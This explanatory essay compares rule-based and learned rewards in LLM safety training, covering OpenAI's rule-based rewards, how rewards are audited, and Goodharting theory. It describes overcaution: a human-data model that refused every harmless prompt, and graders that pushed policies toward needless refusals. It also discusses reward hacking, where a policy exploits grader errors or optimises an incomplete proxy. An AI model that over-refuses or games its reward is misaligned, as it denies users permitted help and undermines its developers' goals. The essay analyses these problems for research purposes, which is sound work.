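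The loss used to train an ordinary reward model, −log P, never reaches zero, so it always favours a wider gap between the two responses' scores. The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches 1 point. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should enforce the safety policy without changing the total reward more than necessary, so that the learned reward can still guide qualities such as writing style.

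Because the rule score and the learned score are added, however, a high enough learned score can always outweigh the rules. With the doubled weights, the ideal refusal totals 3.2, but a response with disallowed content would total 3.5 if the helpful-only model gave it 5.5. *QA-LIGN* (2025), which also splits principles into yes-or-no checks and graded questions, prevents this by using either the average of the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scores or the harmlessness score alone, whichever is lower. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −1 for harmlessness gets −1.

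Fitting about twenty weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and Mu and colleagues estimate that about 300 prompts per response type are enough. They can test the fitted weights before any reinforcement learning by counting how often the total reward ranks a flawed response above the ideal one. With their largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for requests the model should answer.

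People write the propositions and the ranking, but an algorithm fits the weights for one particular reward model. If the developers replace that reward model, they have to fit the weights again.

### Rules against human ratings

The main experiment compared three models of about GPT-4's size:

- The helpful-only model had no safety data.
- The human-data model learned from people who already knew the policy well. For each safety prompt, they rated four responses from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal one.
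- The rules model used the grader and the fitted weights. The only human labels were on 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

The two safety-trained models used the same set of about 6,700 safety prompts, many of which a model should answer. Before reinforcement learning, both also learned to imitate ideal responses, which people chose or wrote for one model and a language model wrote for the other.

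The researchers tested the models in several ways. In the human evaluation, members of the team judged responses without knowing which model had written them. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots, from which an automatic filter picked 790 unsafe prompts. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. These are the percentages for each model:

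| Training | Human evaluation: not unsafe | Human evaluation: not over-refusing | WildChat: not unsafe | XSTest: not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Human data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

One prompt was a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The human-data model apologised and refused, while the rules model answered.

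General ability fell little, if at all. The rules model scored 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 75.6% for the human-data model and 75.9% for the helpful-only model. Each score has an uncertainty of nearly one percentage point. Differences on three other tests were also small.

The researchers combine the two percentages from the human evaluation into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The rules model scores 97.1, the helpful-only model 95.8 and the human-data model 91.7, so on this measure even a model with no safety data beats the one trained on human safety ratings. The score treats an unsafe answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. A developer worried about weapons advice might accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one unsafe answer, and would then prefer the human-data model.

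The 97.3% also makes the model look safer than it is. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal. The standard error would be about 1.9 points if the figure covered only those 70, but the paper gives 0.9, so the figure evidently includes responses to harmless prompts. It is consistent with 9 unsafe responses out of 330. If all nine were answers to requests the model should have refused, it failed on about 13% of those 70 prompts.

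WildChat gives a clearer picture because the filter had flagged every prompt. On a measure based on the researchers' own propositions, the rules model gave unsafe responses 4.0% of the time and the human-data model 0.2%. Two separate classifiers, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, classified about 4% to 5% of the rules model's responses as unsafe and about 1% of the human-data model's.

The proposition-based measure has another problem, because the grader that produced the reward also helped score the test. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could score well on both. The researchers acknowledge this risk and reduced it by using new prompts and converting the probabilities to yes-or-no answers without the fitted weights. The human evaluation and the separate classifiers show the same pattern without relying on the grader, so the overlap cannot explain the main result.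 However, the human judges belonged to the team, so they were well placed to judge whether a response followed OpenAI's policy, but not whether ordinary users would find it reasonable.

### The model that refused everything

The human-data model in this comparison was a second attempt. The first refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, so it also got a perfect safety score.

The researchers traced the problem to the ratings. They had asked the raters to collect varied responses but had not specified how many harmless prompts needed an example of a refusal. The training set had 2,679 prompts to answer and 2,679 that called for a hard refusal. The prompts that called for a hard refusal supplied plenty of refusals marked as good, but only about a third of the prompts to answer had a refusal marked as bad. As a result, refusals marked as good outnumbered those marked as bad by three to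 one.

The learned reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its comparisons, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to produce a policy that always refused. To fix this, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals by hand, replaced a flawed response for every harmless prompt with one of them, and retrained both the reward model and the policy.

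With a rule, if the policy refuses a harmless request during training, the grader reads that refusal and the reward falls, even if nobody thought to include such an example in a dataset. Mistakes are also quicker to fix, because a better instruction to the grader applies to every response at once, while a better instruction to raters may mean throwing away their old ratings and collecting new ones.

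The episode also makes the comparison less conclusive. Even the repaired model refused about 15% of the harmless prompts in the human evaluation, and more examples of bad refusals might have lowered that rate further. The rules achieved a better balance than this particular set of human ratings did after one round of repairs, but the experiment can't show that people are worse at judging refusals.

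Evidence from a different kind of training supports the explanation that the data caused the problem. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests by imitating example refusals. Harmful requests also contain harmless words, so a model trained to refuse a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents can also learn to refuse harmless questions about filing cabinets.

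They started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. After training on harmful requests mixed with about 22,000 ordinary ones, it refused 96% of the grade-school maths problems in a standard test. They then replaced the ordinary requests with just 248 harmless ones that closely resembled the harmful ones, and the figure fell to 1%. On one test of harmful requests, however, the share that it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. (They detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".)

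Training with rules still requires balanced data, because a rule can only correct behaviour on prompts that come up in training. When Mu and colleagues increased the share of prompts that called for a hard refusal, the model they trained with rules became safer but refused more harmless requests. It was also poor at the style of soft refusals until they raised the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter as many as the harmless prompts to about as many.

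### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained smaller policies, using about 0.5% of the computation of the large ones. The last column gives the share of responses to hard-refusal prompts that had the ideal style:

| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
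| Rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Human data and rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Synthetic examples, no rules in the reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rules, no synthetic examples | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Rules, no learned reward on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Rules with hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules with hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The headings of the first two columns appear to be swapped in the original paper, and this table corrects them. As printed, the human-data model would be unsafe a quarter of the time and almost never refuse a harmless request, which contradicts the rest of the paper. According to the text, adding rules to the human-data reward cut over-refusal by 16 points, which matches the rise from 75.3% to 91.7% under the corrected headings. For a model trained on outdated safety data, the text reports that adding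 rules improved safety and cut over-refusal by 10 points. The two rows for that model match the text only with the headings as printed, so the original table seems to mix the two orders.

The human-data model also had a better refusal style, even though the propositions describe the ideal refusal in detail. Combining the two rewards gave intermediate results on all three measures, which might suit a developer who finds rules alone too permissive.

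This experiment does not show that rules can replace a learned reward. The main version kept the helpful-only reward model for all prompts. In the version closest to removing it, safety prompts used only the rules, while other prompts kept the learned reward. Safety hardly changed, and over-refusal rose by 2.4 points, not much more than the measurement uncertainty. The rules alone were mostly sufficient for safety prompts, but nobody tested whether they could teach a model to write a good essay, which the researchers expect to be harder.

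Some of the improvement came from the synthetic examples of ideal responses. Training the model to imitate them, with no rules in the reward, raised safety by about 4 points. This training had no lasting effect on refusal style, which scored 0% after reinforcement learning with the helpful-only reward.

The researchers set the weights for the five classes by hand at 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and −1, and gave individual propositions no weights. The resulting model was safer than one trained with fitted weights, but it was also more likely to refuse harmless requests, and it hardly ever refused in the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten restored that style but made over-refusal worse. A sensible written policy can therefore still produce poor behaviour if the weights do not suit the learned reward.

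The grader also has to be accurate. On the 518 labelled responses, average accuracy over all the propositions rose with grader size, from 44% to 68%, 75% and 94%. The smallest grader therefore did worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on individual propositions was erratic among the smaller graders. For recognising a statement of inability, it was 6%, 94%, 29% and 98%, from the smallest grader to the largest. Even the largest grader was right only 83% of the time about whether a response fully answered the request.

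Bad graders mostly made the policy refuse too many harmless requests. Its safety was about the same with all four graders, but over-refusal fell as the grader improved. Refusal style was good with small graders, worse with medium ones and good again with the largest. The researchers suggest that small graders mainly encouraged refusal, so the policy refused often and learned to do it well. A developer who tested only for safety would therefore not notice the over-refusal that an unreliable grader can cause.

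The rules needed far fewer human labels. When the researchers cut the human ratings to 518 responses, the model trained on them did worse than both the rules model and the full human-data model. They call this a rough comparison because different people labelled the two sets. The label count also leaves out the work of writing the policy and repeatedly revising the grader's instructions, as well as the moderation model needed to find suitable prompts.

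### Use at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI reported that it had used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep doing so. Its later reasoning models learned to consult the safety policy as they reasoned. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company moved from refusals towards partial but safe answers with GPT-5. During GPT-5's training, a grader still applied a written policy to the model's responses.

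OpenAI released its code, the grader's instructions and examples of the synthetic data. Outside researchers have since borrowed parts of the design, often in a simpler form, but have not repeated the comparison with human ratings in their papers. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) explicitly adopts the style of Mu and colleagues' rewards, but uses a safety classifier, Qwen-3-Guard, in place of a long list of propositions, and sets the points by hand. A safe response to a harmful request earns 1.5 points. A safe response to a request that is merely sensitive earns 0.5, plus 1 more if it answers the request, so over-refusing loses two thirds of the available reward. The model can look up safety rules while it answers, and if it fakes a lookup, the whole reward becomes zero.

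*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a judge's word probabilities. The judge answers separate questions about ten kinds of harm. The reward is −1 for an unsafe response, 1.25 for a safe one and 2.5 for a safe one that is also friendly, such as a refusal that suggests a legal alternative. The judge is the policy model itself, whereas OpenAI used a separate, fixed grader.

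Some of these systems still use learned rewards. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a learned reward model's score with the verdict of a language model that checks for refusals. As in OpenAI's system, the learned reward encourages helpful answers, while the written rule discourages a fault that is easy to describe.

*SAVeR²* (2026) found that the grader's scores came significantly closer to those of human annotators when it had detailed written guidelines for scoring the reasoning and the final answer. The reward in *SAVeR²* is also a weighted sum, and here equal weights on the three adjustable terms gave the best results on two tests of resistance to harmful requests.

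## What can an auditor check in a rule-based reward that a learned one hides?

To audit a reward is to find out what it pays for, preferably before a model has learned from it. This involves several tasks, and a learned reward model is not equally bad at all of them:

| Task | Rule checked by a program | Rule judged by a grader | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the criterion | Yes, as code | Yes, though the grader may read it differently | No, only the labels and the instructions to labellers |
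| Test chosen cases before training | Yes | Yes, but verdicts can vary | Yes |
| Log what moved a score | Each term | Each verdict and its weight | Only the total |
| Trace a bad behaviour | To a line of code | To a rule, a weight or a grader's mistake | To a pattern in the scores, sometimes to the labels |
| Change one criterion | Edit the code | Edit the text, perhaps refit the weights | Change the data and retrain |
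| Keep a dated record | Versions of the code | Versions of the text, weights and grader | Versions of the network and data, with no statement of what changed |

Rules have their smallest advantage over learned rewards in testing, because an auditor can give any reward two answers and see which scores higher. With a learned model, it is hard to know which answers to try. Mu and colleagues' first human-trained reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. They could have found this before training the policy by comparing average scores, but they made the comparison only after the policy had refused everything. Written rules help an auditor choose what to test. For example, a rule about apologies is a reason to try answers with and without one.

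### Why does the model apologise so much?

Suppose a company trains an assistant with the kind of reward Mu and colleagues designed, and the assistant starts ordinary answers with "I'm sorry for any confusion".

The auditor first reads the rules. They require an apology only in refusals, but the reward still has a separate fitted weight for an apology in an ordinary answer.

One possible cause is that the program applied the wrong rules. An automatic labeller decided which type of response each prompt called for, and people agreed with only 90% of its hard-refusal labels. On some of the other 10%, the model may have earned points for apologising and refusing when it should have answered. Another possible cause is that the grader misjudged the responses. The largest grader was right about apologies 91% of the time, and the smallest 38%.

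If the labels and the grader's verdicts are correct, the auditor can compare the logged scores of two answers that differ only in the apology. The numbers here are invented:

| Term | With apology | Without apology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned helpfulness score | 2.6 | 2.1 | +0.5 |
| Rule term for apologies | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Other rule terms | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.4 | 3.1 | +0.3 |

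The rule penalizes the apology, but the learned model adds more reward for it than the rule subtracts. Changing the rule's weight from −0.2 to −0.6 would reverse the order, with totals of 3.0 and 3.1. Before any further training, the auditor can then check on stored examples whether the new reward still ranks good answers above bad ones.

If the company had used only the learned model, the auditor would have only the first row. Repeating the comparison on thousands of answers could show that apologies raise the score, but not why. Mu and colleagues suspect that their helpfulness data encouraged politeness in general, but this is a guess about what many labels had in common. To remove the preference, the company would have to either add a rule or collect comparisons that contradict the preference and retrain the network.

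OpenAI traced a real verbal habit in a similar way in 2026, after ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and found one reward signal that favoured the outputs with the words. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that this signal scored the versions with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI then removed the signal.

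This method needs only scores, so it works for both rules and learned models. But the company has to log each reward signal separately, because a combined score would not show which signal was responsible.

### Looking inside a learned reward

Some researchers have tried to make the learned model itself readable. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that splits a learned score into parts. Each layer of a reward model adds a list of numbers to a running total, h. The last step multiplies h by a fixed list of weights, w, and adds a constant:

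score = w · h + b

Because h is a sum, the score is one too:

score = w · (input) + w · (first layer's contribution) + … + w · (last layer's contribution) + b

An auditor can calculate exactly how many points each component added to the score. Nadaf did this for two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses. In Skywork-Reward, the gap in score between the better and worse response usually reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The largest contributions came from the last few layers.

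The arithmetic is exact, but it does not show what the score depends on. To find that out, Nadaf ran the model on the better response, replaced one component's activity with its activity on the worse response, and measured the change in score. For one pair about helpfulness, the three largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points) all came from the last three layers, but the three largest changes from replacing a component (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points) all came from the first two.

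The rank correlation between components' contributions and their effects averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM, whereas it would be close to 1 if contributions predicted effects. These averages are rough, because the full test used only one pair for each of three topics, but they are a good reason not to treat a component's contribution as the cause of a score.

An auditor also needs criteria in words, which a result like "layer 31 added 5.6 points" doesn't provide. The library therefore searches for directions in the network's activity that correspond to concepts. In Skywork-Reward, pushing the activity towards "verbosity", "agreement", "confidence" or "hedging" raised the score, even though the last two are near opposites. But when Nadaf compared finished answers, the same model gave lower scores to the longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions. Each of those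 comparisons used only two or three pairs, so either result could be misleading. An auditor checking whether this model rewards wordiness would find evidence on both sides.

A different approach is to build the reward model with readable parts from the start. The concept-bottleneck reward model of Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, first scores a response on ten concepts, including correctness, safety, verbosity and readability. A second network reads the prompt and gives each concept a weight:

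score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

If correctness has a weight of 2 and the response scores 0.9 on it, correctness adds 1.8 points. This formula resembles the one Mu and colleagues used, but its weights change from prompt to prompt and no written rule determines them.

Laguna and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of two responses was better on each concept. Such labels are expensive, so they used the reward model to select the labels likely to be most informative. The reward model learned the concepts faster than with randomly chosen labels, but became no better at predicting which response was preferred. This is a problem for an auditor, because the concept scores can be less accurate without making the final choices any worse.

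The experiment also could not show whether ten concepts are enough, because the researchers calculated the "preferred" response from those ten concept labels alone. They warn about leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. A score labelled "helpfulness" might partly measure length, and the formula would look the same.

### Extracting rules from preferences

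Developers can look for written rules that explain the preferences a network would have learned from, instead of trying to explain the network's scores. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave 256 pairs of responses to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and had it reason about why the preferred response in each pair was better. The model then extracted rules from its reasoning and merged those that overlapped, which cut the list to 1% or 2% of its original size. One rule is that the assistant should avoid assumptions when a request is ambiguous.

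During training, a small grader answers yes or no for each rule, and the program adds this to a learned reward:

rule reward = 10 × (rules met / all rules) − 7.5

A response that meets 80% of the rules scores 0.5. On a test that corrects for length, the trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the best model trained without the rules won 16.8%.

An auditor who reads only the public list of rules would miss a condition that applies to every rule on it. The grader is instructed to answer yes only if the response is also concise. In two runs that left out this condition, the rescaling, or both, the win rates were 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than without rules.

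Wang and Xiong also asked the grader the same question about the same response 100 times, with some randomness in its answers. On average, about 83% of the answers agreed with the majority, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They consider this a high degree of consistency, though roughly one answer in six differed from the majority. They turned the randomness off for training, which makes the grader's verdicts repeatable, but a doubtful verdict may still be wrong.

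*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, first known as Auto-Rubric, that tests each criterion before keeping it. A language model proposes criteria for a pair of responses, and a judge uses them to choose one. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. A second step selects criteria that differ as much as possible from one another and stops when new ones mostly repeat the list. After 70 pairs, the method produced about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings.

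They tested the criteria on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models:

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with no criteria | 74.37% |
| Qwen3-8B with a hand-written prompt | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B with the extracted criteria | 80.91% |
| Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B | 78.20% |
| Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 | 86.50% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that 70 pairs gave better results than the 26 million used to train the Qwen-based Skywork model. This comparison overstates the criteria's contribution, because most of the judge's ability was already in its weights. The criteria added 6.5 points, while an existing hand-written prompt added 4.6. An auditor who reads the criteria therefore learns what the judge was asked to consider, but little about how it reaches most of its decisions.

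Rules extracted this way also may not be the reasons for the choices they predict. If labellers prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers happen to include more links, the rule "includes links" will predict their choices too.

### Recording how each label was made

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, store the steps that lead to each preference label. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, fills in a form with ten entries. Six describe the prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. Four describe the response, such as whether it refuses. Eight written rules turn the form into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response is better:

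helpful compliance > justified refusal > partial compliance > unjustified refusal > harmful compliance

Anyone with the stored forms can recompute all 465 labels in the dataset without running the language model again. The form has ten possible topics and nine yes-or-no entries, so it can be filled in 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 ways. A solver proved that no two rules can give the same form different verdicts, and a check of every possible form found 476 to which no rule applies. A learned reward model has too many possible inputs to check exhaustively.

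The records also show that an earlier version described the same prompt differently for the two responses in 291 of 481 pairs, because the language model filled in the whole form separately for each response. When Lyu and Rahmani had it describe each prompt once and reused the description, 65 of the 465 labels were reversed.

An auditor can find other problems by reading the rules. One rule gives any useful answer the worst verdict, harmful compliance, if the topic is sensitive and the user asks how to do something. Chemistry counts as a sensitive topic, so if the language model classifies a question about preparing a solution for a school experiment as chemistry, a correct answer will rank below a refusal. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that the form does not distinguish harmful instructions from a safe and useful alternative.

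A label that an auditor can recompute may still be wrong. Six people labelled 200 prompts, and the model's entries matched their most common answer 100% of the time on whether a prompt was fictional, but only 76% of the time on whether it asked for step-by-step instructions. All 43 mistakes on that second entry were false positives, which on a sensitive topic can cause a good answer to be labelled "harmful compliance". For eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful ones about self-harm, the model wrote a refusal or a supportive message instead of filling in the form. The records were therefore missing in one of the areas where an auditor would most want them. Nobody checked the four entries about responses against human judgement.

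Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B on the labels with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, and refusals of toxic prompts fell from 86.1% to 85.0%. They also compared the rules with direct verdicts from the same language model on 443 of the pairs. Training on the rule-based labels gave a refusal rate 5.1 points lower on harmless prompts, with no detectable difference on toxic ones. But the rule-based method had selected the pairs, and they detected refusals by wording, so they did not measure whether the answers were safe or helpful.

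They also did not test whether people find more mistakes with the records than without them. This is the most important missing experiment for the claim that rules are easier to audit, and it would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could plant errors in both kinds of reward, give auditors a fixed amount of time, and count how many errors they find in each.

### What remains hard to read

Even when every rule is public, their combined effect can be hard to work out. In the reward that Mu and colleagues designed, no single number gives the value of an apology in a hard refusal, because the apology affects the reward both through its own weight and through the class scores, which are products of several probabilities. If the grader's probability of an apology drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the ideal class's score, before rescaling, falls to a ninth of its value. That changes the reward a great deal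 for an otherwise perfect refusal. For a response with disallowed content, the ideal score was already close to zero, so only the apology's own weight makes much difference.

The fitted weights are also easy to misread. They correct one learned reward model, so a low weight may mean that this model already rewards the trait, not that the policy's writers consider it unimportant. An auditor can log each question put to the grader and the grader's answer, but not the reason for the answer.

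Even when auditors can read the reward, they still have to test the finished model, because they can't predict all of its behavior from the reward. The rules for R1-Zero didn't mention response length or self-checking, yet both increased during training. OpenAI applied the goblin reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other parts of its models. An auditor who had read that reward and knew where it applied would have had no particular reason to look for goblins elsewhere.

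### Who gets to see the rules

Most of these checks require access to the rules. Wang and Xiong describe the rule sets used in industry as largely proprietary, with few public ones. None of the best-known disclosures is a complete set of rules for a current commercial model. OpenAI printed one example of the grader's instructions in its report on GPT-4. DeepSeek published the formula for R1's mixed reward, but not the criteria of the learned reward models, which nobody wrote down. Mu and colleagues say that the content policy they published is only an example and "does not reflect any real content policies".

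European law requires some disclosure, though not to the public. *Annex XI* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Developers must document these "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep the documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since August 2025.

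The quoted phrase does not mention rewards, rules or weights, so a developer might answer it with a sentence about helpfulness and safety, or with the full reward and a history of its changes. If the AI Office asked for more detail, a company with written rules could hand over the criteria. A company with only a learned reward model could hand over its labelling instructions and data, but officials would still have to work out what the model had learned.

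Outsiders can also try to infer a reward from behaviour. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collect responses to the same prompts from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and train a network to recognise which came from the later model. The network's score is their reconstruction of the reward, and a further step splits it into features people can inspect. In experiments where the true reward was known, the reconstruction correlated with it at 0.89 or higher. But the method needs the earlier model, which a company may keep private too, and some known examples of reward hacking to identify the features responsible. Beigi and colleagues also point out that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so even a perfect match would not show which rules the company wrote.

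## Do explicit rules reduce Goodharting?

Rules that a program checks prevent most Goodharting that exploits scoring errors. A policy can rarely get a wrong answer past a good answer matcher, whereas it often learns to fool a neural reward model. But even an accurate check does not stop the policy from neglecting whatever the rule leaves out.

### Measurement error and omission

Suppose a publisher trains a model to summarise articles and rewards summaries that cover every main point. The score can fail through measurement error, if the checker credits a point that the summary never makes. It can also fail through omission, because the criterion does not mention accuracy. A summary could cover every point, get half of them wrong, and still receive full marks.

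Learned rewards suffer from two mismatches, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: one between the reward model and its labels, and one between the labels and what people want. A network that predicted the human judges perfectly would still have rewarded the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The hand-written backflip formula had no measurement error, but it left out how the flip looked.

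More data, a larger network or an exact program can reduce measurement error, but none of them adds a missing criterion.

### How learned rewards go wrong

To isolate measurement error, Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score. The labels could not omit any part of the goal, because the goal was defined as the gold score.

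They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. These formulas fitted the gold score, starting from 0:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

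Roughly, α measures how much each step away from the starting model helps at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to 0 when d = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the score peaks at about 150 responses and returns to 0 at about 24 million.

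The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The effect was much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

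The gold score can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. If the errors were random noise, and both they and true quality were normally distributed with the same variance, half of every point gained on the proxy would be real, and the gold score would keep rising. Errors can get worse when, for example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the network keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this growth in errors is the main cause of the decline. They also warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their GPT-3 models could not do.

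Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, does not avoid Goodharting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how the achievable gain depends on both the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K:

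gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. If K grows well beyond log M, the policy is mostly exploiting errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

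The limit exists because the reward model estimates the quality of new responses from a fixed set of old comparisons. A program that checks answers can apply its rule directly to any response the policy writes. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect less over-optimisation from rules, but it concerns only measurement error.

### An exact rule that leaves something out

Suppose the publisher's model has ten units of effort to divide between completeness, c, and accuracy, a. More effort on either makes the summary better, but each extra unit helps less than the one before:

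true value = √c + √a

The best split is five units each, for a value of 4.47. Now suppose the reward is c alone, and the program measures it perfectly. A policy that starts with most of its effort on accuracy moves down this table as training goes on:

| Completeness (the reward) | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The reward rises at every step, while the true value rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models that made errors, but here there are no errors. A developer who saw only the two curves could not tell whether errors had caused the fall.

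A flawed learned reward can do better than this exact rule. Suppose a network weights completeness correctly but gives accuracy only half its proper weight, so its reward is √c + ½√a. The policy then puts eight units into completeness and two into accuracy, for a true value of 4.24 instead of 3.16. The advantage would disappear if the policy found strange text the network scored far too highly. A developer choosing between the two rewards therefore has to compare the harm from the rule's omissions with the harm from the network's errors.

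In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a designer who cares about several attributes of the world, rewards only some of them, and leaves an agent to allocate limited resources. They proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could take resources from that attribute and use them to earn more reward.

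How bad this is depends on how low the neglected attributes can go. In the summary example, accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and a neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Rewarding only the first two raises overall value at first, but it then levels off and drops.

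These results assume that improving one attribute means giving up some of another. A model may not have to give up much to solve more equations correctly, so leaving an attribute out of the reward can do little harm. For example, R1-Zero's accuracy rule left out readability, and DeepSeek fixed the resulting problem in R1 by adding a language reward.

That repair resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whatever currently matters most. In the summary example, the publisher would reward completeness until both qualities had five units and then change the rule. Their guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the updates and never wastes what it takes from a neglected attribute. Somebody also has to notice what the rule is missing before it can be updated.

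### Why no incomplete rule comes with a guarantee

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can optimise a proxy without any risk. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward:

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

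In their main example, a robot can clean three rooms, and the owner values each at 1 point. Suppose the proxy gives the robot 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. To earn more, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rooms that earn points, and the only room it can skip in exchange is the kitchen. The owner never ends up worse off, so this proxy is unhackable even though it is incomplete. If only the attic earned points, the proxy would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more.

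The safe case depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 points under the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, which earns 0.6 and is worth 0.6. The proxy therefore favours the second policy, although it is worth less to the owner.

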